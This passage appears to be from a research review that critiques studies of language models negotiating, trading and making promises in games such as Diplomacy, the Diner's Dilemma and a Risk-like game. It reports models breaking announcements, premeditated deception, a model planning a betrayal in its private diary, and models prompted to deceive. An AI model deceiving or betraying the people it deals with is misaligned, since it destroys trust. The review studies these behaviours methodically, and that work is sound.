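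Even a move towards equal shares is ambiguous. Each prompt stated how quickly a deal lost value for each side, and in theory the more patient side could demand much more. When the buyer was the impatient one, its predicted share was about 13% of the surplus, but it got 40%. When the seller was impatient, the buyer's predicted share was about 91%, but it got only 71%. All nine models divided the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. They may have favored even splits, or they may not have worked out how much their advantage was worth.

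Other evidence supports the second explanation. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues gave models information about what the other side wanted. The models represented this information accurately and early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. A model that knows its opponent's weak point and doesn't exploit it can therefore look considerate when it has only failed to use that knowledge in its offers.

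To separate skill from motive, a researcher could first ask each model to calculate both parties' profits from a set of contracts. If a model gets these right and still offers its counterpart more than it needs to, miscalculation is an unlikely explanation. The researcher could also add a worked example of the profit calculation to the prompt. If the generous offers then disappear, they were probably mistakes.

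### Similar totals from different conduct

Two groups can create the same amount of value while bargaining in quite different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three trade colored chips. Each player starts with ten chips of each color. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colors. Players take turns offering chips of one color for chips of another, and each makes three offers. If both other players accept an offer, the trade goes to one of them at random.

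The researchers recruited 216 people and paid them according to their gains. They then replayed the same starting positions with separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game. With three colors, the human groups achieved 59% of the largest possible joint surplus and the GPT-4o groups achieved 62%. Across all versions of the game, Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45% and the Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80%.

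A Bayesian agent starts by treating all possible values for the other players as equally likely. It assumes that players accept any trade that benefits them immediately. For each possible offer, it multiplies its own gain by the chance that somebody will accept, and it makes the offer with the highest product. After each response, it rules out the values that don't fit and recalculates.

Suppose such an agent values blue chips at $0.90 and wants ten of them on the first turn. If it offers nine green chips and another player accepts, it gains $4.50. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the other two players values blue chips low enough to accept. The offer is worth $2.82 on average, more than any other offer of green chips for ten blue ones, so the agent makes it even though such offers fail more than a third of the time. In the actual games, the Bayesian agents generally asked for more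 chips than they offered, and other players often refused.

People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. Qian and colleagues interpret this as a fairness norm, and 56 of the participants' descriptions of their strategies mention collaboration, though 112 mention maximizing profit. But trading equal numbers of chips doesn't divide the surplus equally, because the players value the chips differently. An equal trade can also cost the proposer very little. In the example above, offering ten green chips for ten blue ones would be worth $2.77 on average, only five cents less than the agent's best offer. If the agent valued blue chips at $0.60, however, the equal trade would be worth $0.69 and the best offer (seven green chips) $1.20. Equal offers are much better evidence of a fairness norm when they cost the proposer more, as in this second case. Qian and colleagues don't separate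 such cases from those where an equal offer costs little.

The language models tended to offer more chips than they asked for, sometimes as many as five for one, and they proposed trades that would have lost them money more often than people did. Other copies of the same model usually accepted. GPT-4o's groups thus matched the human total by making concessions, which a measure of joint surplus doesn't show. These offers could reflect a habit of accommodating others, which Qian and colleagues suggest may come from training on cooperative dialogue, or they could be errors. The game was hard for models of that period. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which were released later than the models in the main experiment, couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

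GPT-4o also tended to commit its chips too early. In one of the paper's examples, a player trades nine red chips for nine blue ones and gains $1.80. On the next turn, another player offers ten blue chips for ten red, which would have been worth $2.00, but the first player has only one red chip left. This kind of loss comes from poor planning, and a purely self-interested player can suffer it as easily as a generous one.

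Every group contained only one kind of player, so a GPT-4o agent that gave too much in one trade could receive too much in another. A Bayesian agent would accept the same concessions without returning them, so GPT-4o would probably do worse in a mixed group, even though its own groups did as well as the human ones. Qian and colleagues didn't test mixed groups.

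## Promises that models make and break

In most bargaining experiments so far, a deal took effect as soon as both sides accepted it, so neither side could break it. In practice, a party often promises something first and acts later, when a different action may benefit it more. Shi and colleagues studied this situation in April 2026 by assigning announcements to the models. In July 2026, Shi and other co-authors followed up with *When Agents Lie*, in which the models wrote their own announcements.

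### The incentive to deviate

In the first study, a model reads the rules of a one-round game, the public announcement it has supposedly made, and the other players' announcements. It then chooses an action in private. No other model takes part, so the researchers could put all nine models in the same situations. They used six games with three to five players.

In one example, three players fish in a lake, and each catches 0 to 5 fish. If the total exceeds 9, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. The model has announced a catch of 2, and the other two players have announced 4 each.

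| Model's catch | Total | Lake | Model's payoff | Kind of deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | survives | 0 | altruistic |
| 1 | 9 | survives | 1 | win-win |
| 2 (as announced) | 10 | collapses | 0 | none |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 11 to 13 | collapses | 0 | no effect |

Here, keeping the promise destroys the lake and earns the model nothing, while catching a single fish earns it 1. The incentive to deviate (the deception incentive from the first section) is therefore 1.

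### Four kinds of broken promise

Shi and colleagues sort broken announcements by how breaking them affects the model's own payoff and the group's welfare. Each game has its own measure of group welfare. In the fishing game, it is whether the lake survives.

| Kind | Model's payoff | Group's welfare | Average rate when possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | rises | doesn't fall | 72.9% |
| Selfish | rises | falls | 38.4% |
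| Altruistic | doesn't rise | rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | doesn't rise | doesn't rise | 19.3% |

Each rate covers only the scenarios in which that kind of deviation was possible. The fishing example allows both a win-win deviation and an altruistic one. A model that catches one fish makes the win-win deviation but not the altruistic one, and a model that keeps its word makes neither.

The name "sabotaging" is too harsh for some of these cases. In the worked example, catching 3, 4 or 5 fish harms nobody, because the lake would have collapsed anyway. The example leaves these choices out of all four categories, but the formal definition counts them as sabotage. In the fishing results, the four categories account for every broken announcement, so the published sabotage rates must include harmless changes.

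Some broken announcements are generous. In the weakest-link game, effort is costly and the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward. Suppose a model has announced an effort of 2 and the others have announced 5. If it keeps its word, it earns 2 and the others lose 4 each. If it works at 5 instead, everyone earns 5. This counts as a lie in the overall rate, although most people would welcome it from a colleague.

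### What the average of 56.6% means

The 56.6% average is lower than the 66.7% a model would score if it ignored its own announcement entirely. The scenarios cover every possible announcement equally often, so such a model would break its word half of the time in the three games with two options and five times in six in the three games with six options.

GPT-5 mini scored exactly 66.7%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored within three percentage points of that. The announcement seems to have made almost no difference to these models' choices.

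The table compares the models, with the second column showing the share of its announcements that each model broke across all games. The third column shows this share for the five-player public goods game, counting only cases where the model gained by breaking its announcement. A player in that game gains 0.70 for every token it holds back, always at the others' expense, so a player that announces any contribution above zero can gain by contributing less. The last two columns cover what the models wrote about their choices.

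| Model | Broken, all games | Broken when it paid, public goods | No mention of the announcement | Explicit or strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 98% | 39% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.7% | 100% | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 100% | 45% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 43% | 42% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 58% | 26% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 100% | 19% | 40% |
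| GPT-5 nano | 55.5% | 61% | 81% | 2% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 54.0% | 25% | 47% | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 0% | 59% | 5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B broke promises at the same overall rate, but in the public goods game Qwen broke every promise it could gain by breaking, while Claude broke 58% of such promises. Qwen was more reliable than Claude in the volunteer's dilemma, where everybody loses 5 unless at least one player volunteers. If someone does, volunteers get nothing and the others get 1. With three or four players, Qwen never broke its word, even when it had announced that it wouldn't volunteer, nobody else had offered to, and volunteering would have saved it 5.

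Qwen3-30B broke no promises in the public goods game, which makes it look like the most honest model, but it may simply have repeated the number in the prompt. In the El Farol game, each player decides whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than half of the players go. With three players, Qwen3-30B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both did the opposite of what they had announced in all six scenarios. Three of those six reversals lost money, so neither a commitment to honesty nor the pursuit of profit explains them.

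These rates also leave out some randomness in the models' answers. The researchers asked each model five times per scenario and kept the most common answer, so a model that broke a promise three times out of five is counted the same as one that broke it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 93% of scenarios, but Qwen3-30B did so in only 22%.

### Whether the models noticed

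GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements on a five-point scale. In 50% of cases, the model that made the announcement never mentioned it, and in another 4% it mentioned the announcement without acknowledging any change. In 30% it acknowledged the change in neutral words such as "reconsidering". In 5% it openly described breaking its word, and in 12% it reasoned about strategy, for example by noting that the others might deviate too.

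Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models break promises without verbalising awareness that they are doing so, but this depends on how neutral cases are counted. If neutral cases count as awareness, only four of the nine models (DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-30B) usually failed to acknowledge that they were breaking a promise. Comparisons between developers are also risky, because some companies, including OpenAI, filter the reasoning that outsiders can see.

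A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model was trying to deceive anyone. In one response with the top score, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had announced that it would catch 2 fish but caught none, because it didn't trust the other players' figures and wanted to protect the lake. A model's reasoning also doesn't always match its action. In one case, Qwen3-30B argued for keeping its promise to catch nothing, and then caught 5 fish.

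### Whose promise it is

The models in this study never chose to make the announcements they broke. The prompt describes each announcement only as "You publicly announced" followed by an action, and then asks for a decision. It doesn't call the announcement a promise, and it tells the model to maximise its payout. A model could reasonably treat the announcement as background information rather than as its own commitment.

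Shi and colleagues reply that if models break even the commitments assigned to them, they would probably also break their own. It seems at least as plausible that they would keep their own, because people tend to feel more bound by promises they chose to make.

Some evidence suggests that models accept assigned announcements as their own. In one fishing game, researchers assigned Claude Sonnet 4.5 an announcement of 0 fish, and it caught 5. It explained that it had announced 0 "to encourage others to catch more, making the lake safe". The model invented this dishonest motive, since it hadn't chosen the announcement. The explanation also doesn't make sense, because larger catches by others put the lake at risk. This example weakens the objection a little, but it weakens the awareness scores more, because they rely on explanations like this one.

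A direct test would give a model the same announcement several times but describe it differently each time, for example as the model's own earlier message, an instruction from its employer, or a predecessor's promise. If the rate of broken promises barely changed, who wrote the announcement would matter little.

### Comparing plans, announcements and actions

*When Agents Lie* removes this problem by letting the models write their own announcements. It tests GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in the same six games, in groups of five over ten rounds, with 20 repetitions.

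Each round has three stages. First, each agent privately states the action it intends to take and what it will say. The agents then make public announcements in a fixed order, so later agents can see what earlier ones said. Finally, each agent privately chooses its action. After the round, the agents see the results and rate how much they trust one another on a scale from 1 to 5.

Comparing the stages gives four patterns:

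| Announcement matches plan | Action matches announcement | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | fully honest |
| no | yes | planned to deceive but kept its word |
| yes | no | impulsive deviation |
| no | no | premeditated deception |

Nearly all of GPT-5.2's broken announcements in the Diner's Dilemma were premeditated, compared with only 4.5% in the Volunteer's Dilemma. When it broke an announcement there, it had usually announced what it planned to do, then changed its plan after hearing the others. This may be sensible, since an agent that said it wouldn't volunteer has a good reason to do so if it learns that nobody else will.

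The prompts probably raise the premeditation rate. They ask separately what the agent will do and what it will say, which hints that the two may differ. They also show the agent its private plan again just before it acts, so the plan may influence the action as well as predict it.

The next table shows the share of announcements each model broke in groups made up only of that model, with the average payoff in parentheses. The last column shows the highest average payoff a group could reach.

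| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (2.00) | 26.7% (2.00) | 98.4% (2.99) | 3.00 |
| El Farol | 49.3% (−0.88) | 36.6% (0.71) | 98.6% (0.01) | 4.00 |
| Fishing | 74.2% (1.12) | 53.8% (1.15) | 10.1% (2.05) | 3.00 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2% (−0.73) | 61.9% (−1.39) | 65.7% (−0.38) | 0.80 |
| Public goods | 25.5% (5.15) | 19.8% (5.59) | 87.6% (5.38) | 7.50 |
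| Weakest link | 15.3% (0.62) | 0.0% (5.00) | 25.0% (2.44) | 5.00 |

The 0% and 98.6% that the paper's summary attributes to "the same model" come from Claude and Llama respectively. Each model's rate still varies by more than 60 percentage points between games, so a single honesty score for any of them would be close to meaningless.

These rates aren't directly comparable with those of the first study, because a model that writes its own announcements also affects whether it would gain by breaking them. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word in every round of the weakest-link game, where its groups reached the best outcome and nobody could gain by deviating.

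### Breaking one's word and failing to cooperate

In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who orders it and costs 8, and the cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. Switching to the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, of which the diner pays 1.20 and the other four pay 4.80 between them. Every diner therefore gains by ordering the expensive dish, but each earns only 2 if everyone orders it, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap one.

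GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick agents both did the opposite of what they announced in almost every game, but the Llama agents almost always cooperated and the GPT agents never did. GPT agents mostly announced the cheap dish and always ordered the expensive one, so they earned 2.00. Llama agents announced the expensive dish and almost always ordered the cheap one, so they earned 2.99.

In the first study's terms, each Llama agent told an altruistic lie, since it gave up 3.80 to lower everyone else's bill. It is unclear why the agents announced the expensive dish. They still gave one another an average trust score of only 1.07 out of 5, because the scale measures whether a player follows through on what it says.

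Agents can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and very few by the last. Judging by the payoffs, Claude's average contribution rose from nothing to about 2 of its 5 tokens, while GPT's rose to about 1 token in the second round and then fell back to almost nothing. By the end, GPT was truthfully announcing that it would contribute nothing.

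The first round of the volunteer's dilemma shows a weakness in the first study's categories. Among the Llama agents, 98% announced that they would volunteer, but nobody in any group did, so they all lost 5. If only one agent had broken its promise, the others would still have volunteered, and the broken promise would have counted as win-win in the first study. A deviation that is harmless when one player makes it can hurt everyone when all players do, and copies of the same model are especially likely to deviate together.

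### Payoff gaps in mixed groups

*When Agents Lie* also placed one agent among four agents running a different model. The table shows the results for the Diner's Dilemma, with payoffs from the version in which the lone agent announces first.

| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent's payoff | Others' payoff | Gap | Gap when announcing last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | −1.55 | −2.45 |
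| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | −2.60 | −2.77 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | +1.55 | +4.49 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | +4.04 | +3.56 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

Llama loses to both other models, and does even worse when it hears all their announcements first. Claude and GPT do equally well together because both order the expensive dish. In the first round, they mostly announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced the expensive dish, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0, although their payoffs hadn't changed.

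The paper attributes the gaps to Llama treating announcements as commitments while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. This mismatch is a plausible danger for any system that combines models from different developers, but the evidence that it explains the gaps is weak.

All five diners pay the same share of the bill, so any gap in payoffs comes from how often each model ordered the expensive dish. The payoffs imply that a Llama agent that announced first ordered the cheap dish about 30% of the time among GPT agents and about half the time among Claude agents. Among its own copies, it ordered the cheap dish 99% of the time even though they kept announcing the expensive one, so it was not following their announcements.

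The paper's measure of compliance, how often one agent's action matches another's announcement, doesn't show that Llama follows announcements either. In the group with four Claude agents, Llama's choices matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time, and Claude's matched Llama's 80% of the time. If Llama were following announcements and Claude weren't, Llama's figure should be the higher one. Llama may just be more willing to order the cheap dish. Running the same games without announcements would show how much of the gap between the two models remains.

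The results are stranger still with two Llama agents among three GPT agents, where Llama came out ahead by 2.85. The payoffs imply that the GPT agents ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time, which five GPT agents playing together never did. In the fishing game, a lone GPT agent among Llama agents broke its word 62% or 95% of the time, depending on its position, but two GPT agents did so only 16% of the time. The Llama agents' rate jumped from below 20% to 92%. Either the makeup of the group changes behavior drastically or the labels for some of these conditions are mixed up. The paper doesn't discuss either possibility.

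A payoff gap also isn't always a sign of exploitation. The largest gaps are in the El Farol game, although the paper's text describes the gaps there as minimal. A lone Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 7.40 or 8.55, while the Llama agents earned almost nothing. But Llama agents also earned almost nothing without Claude, because they announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home. Claude gained by taking a place they had left empty. In the Diner's Dilemma, by contrast, four Llama agents earned 1.95 with a Claude agent in the group, compared with 2.99 among themselves.

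### Agreements that change the payoffs

Another approach is to change the game so that players benefit from cooperating. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of doing this. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and prompted every model to maximise its own points.

The models played four games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while the other player gets nothing. In this game, the four mechanisms work as follows:

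- **Repetition.** After each round there is an 80% chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then never again. Steady cooperation earns 10 on average, and defecting throughout earns 7.
- **Reputation.** Players meet a new partner every round and see what that partner did recently. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
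- **Mediation.** Players can hand their decision to a mediator whose rule is public. A good rule is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a defector has to pay the other player 2, cooperating earns 2 whatever the other does, and defecting earns 1.

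The models propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which one to use. In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, though it is also stable for every player to defect.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more gradually become more common. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation.

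| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, almost every model defected almost all the time. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, although it cooperated in 69% of rounds in Affonso's cooperation games, which lasted ten rounds and had prompts that didn't set a goal. Small models and models without reasoning also defected in this experiment, even though the conference summary of *CoopEval* says that smarter models tend to behave more selfishly. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated often, in about half of its choices in most of the games.

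The scores for individual models measure earnings rather than cooperation, so using them to rank cooperativeness would put some models in the wrong order. GPT-4o scored −0.132 without a mechanism because others took advantage of its cooperation. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

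### Norms or incentives

The jump from 0.072 to 0.801 suggests that these models cooperate when doing so raises their own payoff and mostly don't otherwise. Their written reasoning fits this. When they explained why they cooperated under a mechanism, they most often cited their own payoff and what a rational player would do. Without a mechanism, they almost never appealed to trust or the common good.

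That isn't strong evidence that the models lack cooperative norms, because the prompts told them to maximise their own points, and defecting in a one-round prisoner's dilemma does that. Both promise studies gave a similar instruction. To learn what the models would do on their own, researchers would have to drop the instruction or replace it with a goal that leaves room for a norm, such as getting a good deal for a client who also cares about a reputation for honesty.

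The models don't respond perfectly to incentives either. Reputation sustained cooperation much less well than repetition, although it should be able to do about as well, and showing more of the record made it less effective. Under reputation, the models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also cooperated more under reputation when another round was less likely, even though that weakens the incentive to cooperate.

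The two most effective mechanisms, delegation and contracts, also give a model no chance to break its word. A player can't take back a decision it has delegated, and the payments under a contract happen automatically. For a company whose agents deal with other companies' agents, an enforceable agreement therefore looks much safer than an announcement. But real contracts often need one party to pay or deliver later, and that party can refuse, just as a player in the board game Diplomacy can abandon an ally. A version of the contract game in which players decide afterwards whether to make the agreed payment would test whether the models keep the agreements they negotiate.

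## Three or more parties: Diplomacy and other group negotiations

When only two parties negotiate, keeping a promise usually benefits the one who received it. In a three-party negotiation, two can agree to act against the third, so keeping a promise can harm someone who had no part in it. A party can also promise its help to each of two rivals, and it must then break one of those promises.

Alliances tend to be unstable too. Suppose three parties divide 100 points by majority vote, and A and B agree to take 50 each. C, left with nothing, can offer B 60 to change sides. A can then offer C 50, which is more than the 40 C would have kept. Whatever the division, two parties could do better by cutting out the third. Private channels make alliances less stable because C can approach B without A finding out. In Shi and colleagues' matrix games, by contrast, every announcement was public.

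### Counting broken promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom runs a European power such as France or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centers. A power can keep as many armies and fleets as it has centers, and a player who captures 18 centers wins outright. Before each set of moves, players can talk in private. They then write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. Every unit is equally strong, so an attack on a defended province succeeds only if another unit supports it, and that unit may belong to another player. Players therefore need allies, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

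Earlier Diplomacy programs, such as Meta's Cicero, needed special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets ordinary language models play without it. The model under test always played France, and copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model, played the other six powers. Each turn had three rounds of messages, and games stopped in the game year 1925. The researchers tracked promises in eight games for each of Kimi K2, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small, all 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced.

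They used GPT-4o as the judge, in two steps:

1. The first judge reads France's messages and picks out promises, including conditional ones and suggestions that begin with "Let's". It sorts them into defense (such as not attacking), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offense (a joint attack) and support (backing another player's unit). Where it finds several, the researchers keep the one it is most confident about.
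2. The second judge compares the promise with France's next set of orders. It counts a promise as broken if France acted against it, helped somebody else do so, or failed to do what it had promised.

On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, the lowest and highest rates of the four models. The table shows the rates by type of promise, in percent.

| Model | Defense | Neutrality | Offense | Support | Offense and support as a share of all promises |
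|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 | 43.3 |
| Mistral Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 | 40.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 56.3 |

Some of the gap between Kimi and Gemini comes from the kinds of promises they made. Nearly half of Kimi's promises were offensive, compared with a quarter of Gemini's, and every model broke most of its offensive promises. The gap calculated from the rates for each type of promise is 17 points. It would have been 11 points if both models had made Kimi's mix of promises, or 14 if both had made Gemini's.

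All four models broke promises of offense and support much more often than promises of defense and neutrality. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep promises that demand little of them and break those that would most limit their freedom. But a model can keep a promise of defense or neutrality by doing nothing, while a joint attack or a supporting move requires a specific, valid order, and the models often got these orders wrong.

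### When a mistake looks like a betrayal

The game rejected 6% to 14% of each model's orders as invalid. If a retry also fails, the software replaces the order with a "hold", which leaves the unit where it is. A model that tries to support its ally but writes the order incorrectly therefore leaves the ally without help, and the judge can record a betrayal. The same mistake can hide a real betrayal, because an invalid attack on an ally also becomes a hold.

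Suppose a model deliberately breaks 30% of its promises of every kind, and 14% of its orders fail. For promises that need one order, the recorded rate of broken promises is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.14, or about 40%, because failed orders also break 14% of the promises the model tried to keep. For promises not to attack, the recorded rate is 0.30 × 0.86, or about 26%, because only the 86% of hostile orders that go through count against the model. The table extends the calculation to other error rates and to promises that need two orders. It assumes that errors are independent and that the judge sees a hold in place of each failed order.

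| Share of orders that fail | Promise not to attack | Promise that needs one order | Promise that needs two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 6% | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| 14% | 26% | 40% | 48% |
| 50% | 15% | 65% | 83% |

The models broke 66% to 76% of their support promises. Their overall error rates of 6% to 14% are too low to explain this, but Duffy and colleagues report that support orders in particular were often invalid. The prompt lists each unit's legal moves but not the ways it could support another player's units, so the model has to work those out. The prompts also state that the model won't see the full negotiation when it writes its orders, so it may lose track of an agreement that it left out of its summary.

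If half of all support attempts failed for such reasons, a model that deliberately breaks every kind of promise equally often could produce the pattern in the table of betrayal rates. This is only a possibility, because the true failure rate for supporting another player isn't known.

Researchers could check whether a broken promise was a mistake or a betrayal with data that the software already collects. After each negotiation, the model is prompted to state which agreed moves it intends to carry out. A broken promise is a mistake if the model meant to keep it, and a betrayal if the model had already decided to break it. Casey and colleagues drew a similar distinction in Four Bridges, where the game sometimes cut off or delayed messages. They judged the informed agent's honesty by everything it wrote, including text that never arrived, but used only the delivered messages to explain the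 game's outcome. The two readings gave different verdicts in 13 of 392 games.

The Diplomacy measure can also miss betrayals, because it checks only the next set of orders. In one game, Kimi K2 demanded in autumn 1906 that Italy pull back its armies and offered peace in return. Italy complied fully, but Kimi invaded it in spring 1908. Kimi's private diary shows that it planned the attack, which is much better evidence of bad faith than a missing support order. The judges would still have counted the promise as kept unless Kimi had repeated it just before the invasion.

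Eight games per model is a small sample. If a model's betrayal rate varied between games with a standard deviation of 15 points, its average over eight games would have a margin of error of more than ten points either way. The results may also not hold for powers other than France, the only one tested, because the models broke more promises to their immediate neighbors and other powers have different neighbors. The check on the judges was also weak. Three copies of GPT-4o at different randomness settings agreed on 84% of 50 messages, compared with about 68% expected by chance. This shows that the judge is moderately consistent, but it doesn't show whether a person would agree with it.

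### Human players as a comparison

A model's broken promise in Diplomacy is hard to interpret without knowing what people do in the same position. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and models negotiate, but not whether they keep their word. It uses a language model to label messages for eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologizing and reassuring the other player.

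In about 4,000 games between people, players who used any one of the eight tactics more often tended to gain more supply centers that year. The strongest correlation, for discussing moves, was 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. Players in a good position may also have more to discuss and more people who want to talk to them.

Li and colleagues then gave three models 1,000 situations from these games and asked each to reply to the other player's last message. Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, used the most human-like mix of tactics. A version of Llama 3 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from the human mix. All three models used less reassurance and shared personal thoughts less often than people did. Further training on 18,420 human messages from players who went on to gain centers made the models' tactics somewhat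 more human-like.

None of this makes a model more honest, because a reassurance gets the same label whether the player means it or is about to attack, and messages that preceded a gain may include successful lies. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether the retrained models played better.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people and models keep agreements in the same game, a simplified relative of the board game Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages. Players can also help each other by placing troops on another player's territory. As in Diplomacy, the rules don't enforce deals.

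Forty students and faculty members at the University of California, Berkeley, played 82 games, each against three models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with models only. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 Mini and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one with reasoning and one without. GPT-5.2 extracted the agreements from each conversation, and a program checked them against the players' later actions. GPT-5.2 also judged whether a player had been deceptive, using the private reasons the models gave for their messages. People gave no such reasons, so there is no deception rate for them.

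The top three rows of the table cover the 82 starting positions from the human games. The other rows cover 162 positions and show the results of adding an instruction to the prompt of a model drawn from the mix of six.

| Player | Games won | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.5% | | 65.4% |
| Mix of six models | 22.0% | 20.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 31.2% | 77.7% |
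| Mix, no added instruction | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| Told to stay with one partner | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| Told to seek more support | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Told to demand better deals | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

The first version of *Cooperate to Compete* describes people as significantly less reliable than the models. Its figures support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the gap of about five points between people and the mix of models could easily be chance. The abstract of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, makes a narrower claim, comparing only the top-performing people with the top-performing model.

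People and models also made different kinds of agreements. People promised troops to another player in about one of every 16 deals, and the mix of models did so about six times as often. People agreed to fewer things per deal and walked away more often. They closed 73.5% of their negotiations according to the paper's introduction and results table, or 83.5% according to its main text, compared with 94% for the models. A fairer test of reliability would compare people and models on the same kind of promise.

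The share of agreements a model keeps is a poor measure of its honesty. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the mix of models did, yet it deceived its partners more often. When the researchers told models to deceive, the share of negotiations with deception roughly quadrupled, but the share of agreements kept fell by only about eight percentage points. A player can mislead an ally about its plans and still do everything it explicitly promised. The deception rate may include some ordinary secrecy, because the judge also counted hiding one's intentions in bad faith, and the game gives every player a secret goal.

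Deception helped models win, but only about as much as tougher bargaining did. Models told to deceive won 53 of their 162 games, compared with 50 for those told to demand better deals and 36 for those with no added instruction. The opponents were other models, which accepted most deals without a counteroffer, so both approaches may work less well against people.

Duffy and colleagues also found that some models are easy to mislead. They set up a position in which Turkey had six hostile neighbors and rivals, all run by Mistral Small, and told the model playing Turkey how to win them over. Lies and apologies worked markedly more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness.

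### Scored talks with assigned attitudes

In Diplomacy and *Cooperate to Compete*, each model chooses how far to cooperate, but in an older line of work the researchers assign each model's attitude. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts an exercise from negotiation courses. A company wants to build a sports complex, and six parties, including the company, a funder and an environmental group, have to settle five issues, which allow 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for every option and a minimum total it will accept. A deal passes if at least five parties, including the company and the funder, reach their minimum. After 24 turns of public discussion, the company makes the final proposal.

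The researchers told each model to be compromising, greedy or adversarial. A greedy party tries to maximize its own score while aiming for a deal. An adversarial party tries to sabotage the talks, for instance by isolating another party. With GPT-4 in every role, the success rates were as follows.

| Attitudes | Talks that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| All six compromising | 81% |
| Two greedy beneficiaries of the project | 65% |
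| One saboteur who picks its own victim | 63% |
| One saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% |
| One greedy party that wants limits on the project | 57% |
| Greedy company | 27% |

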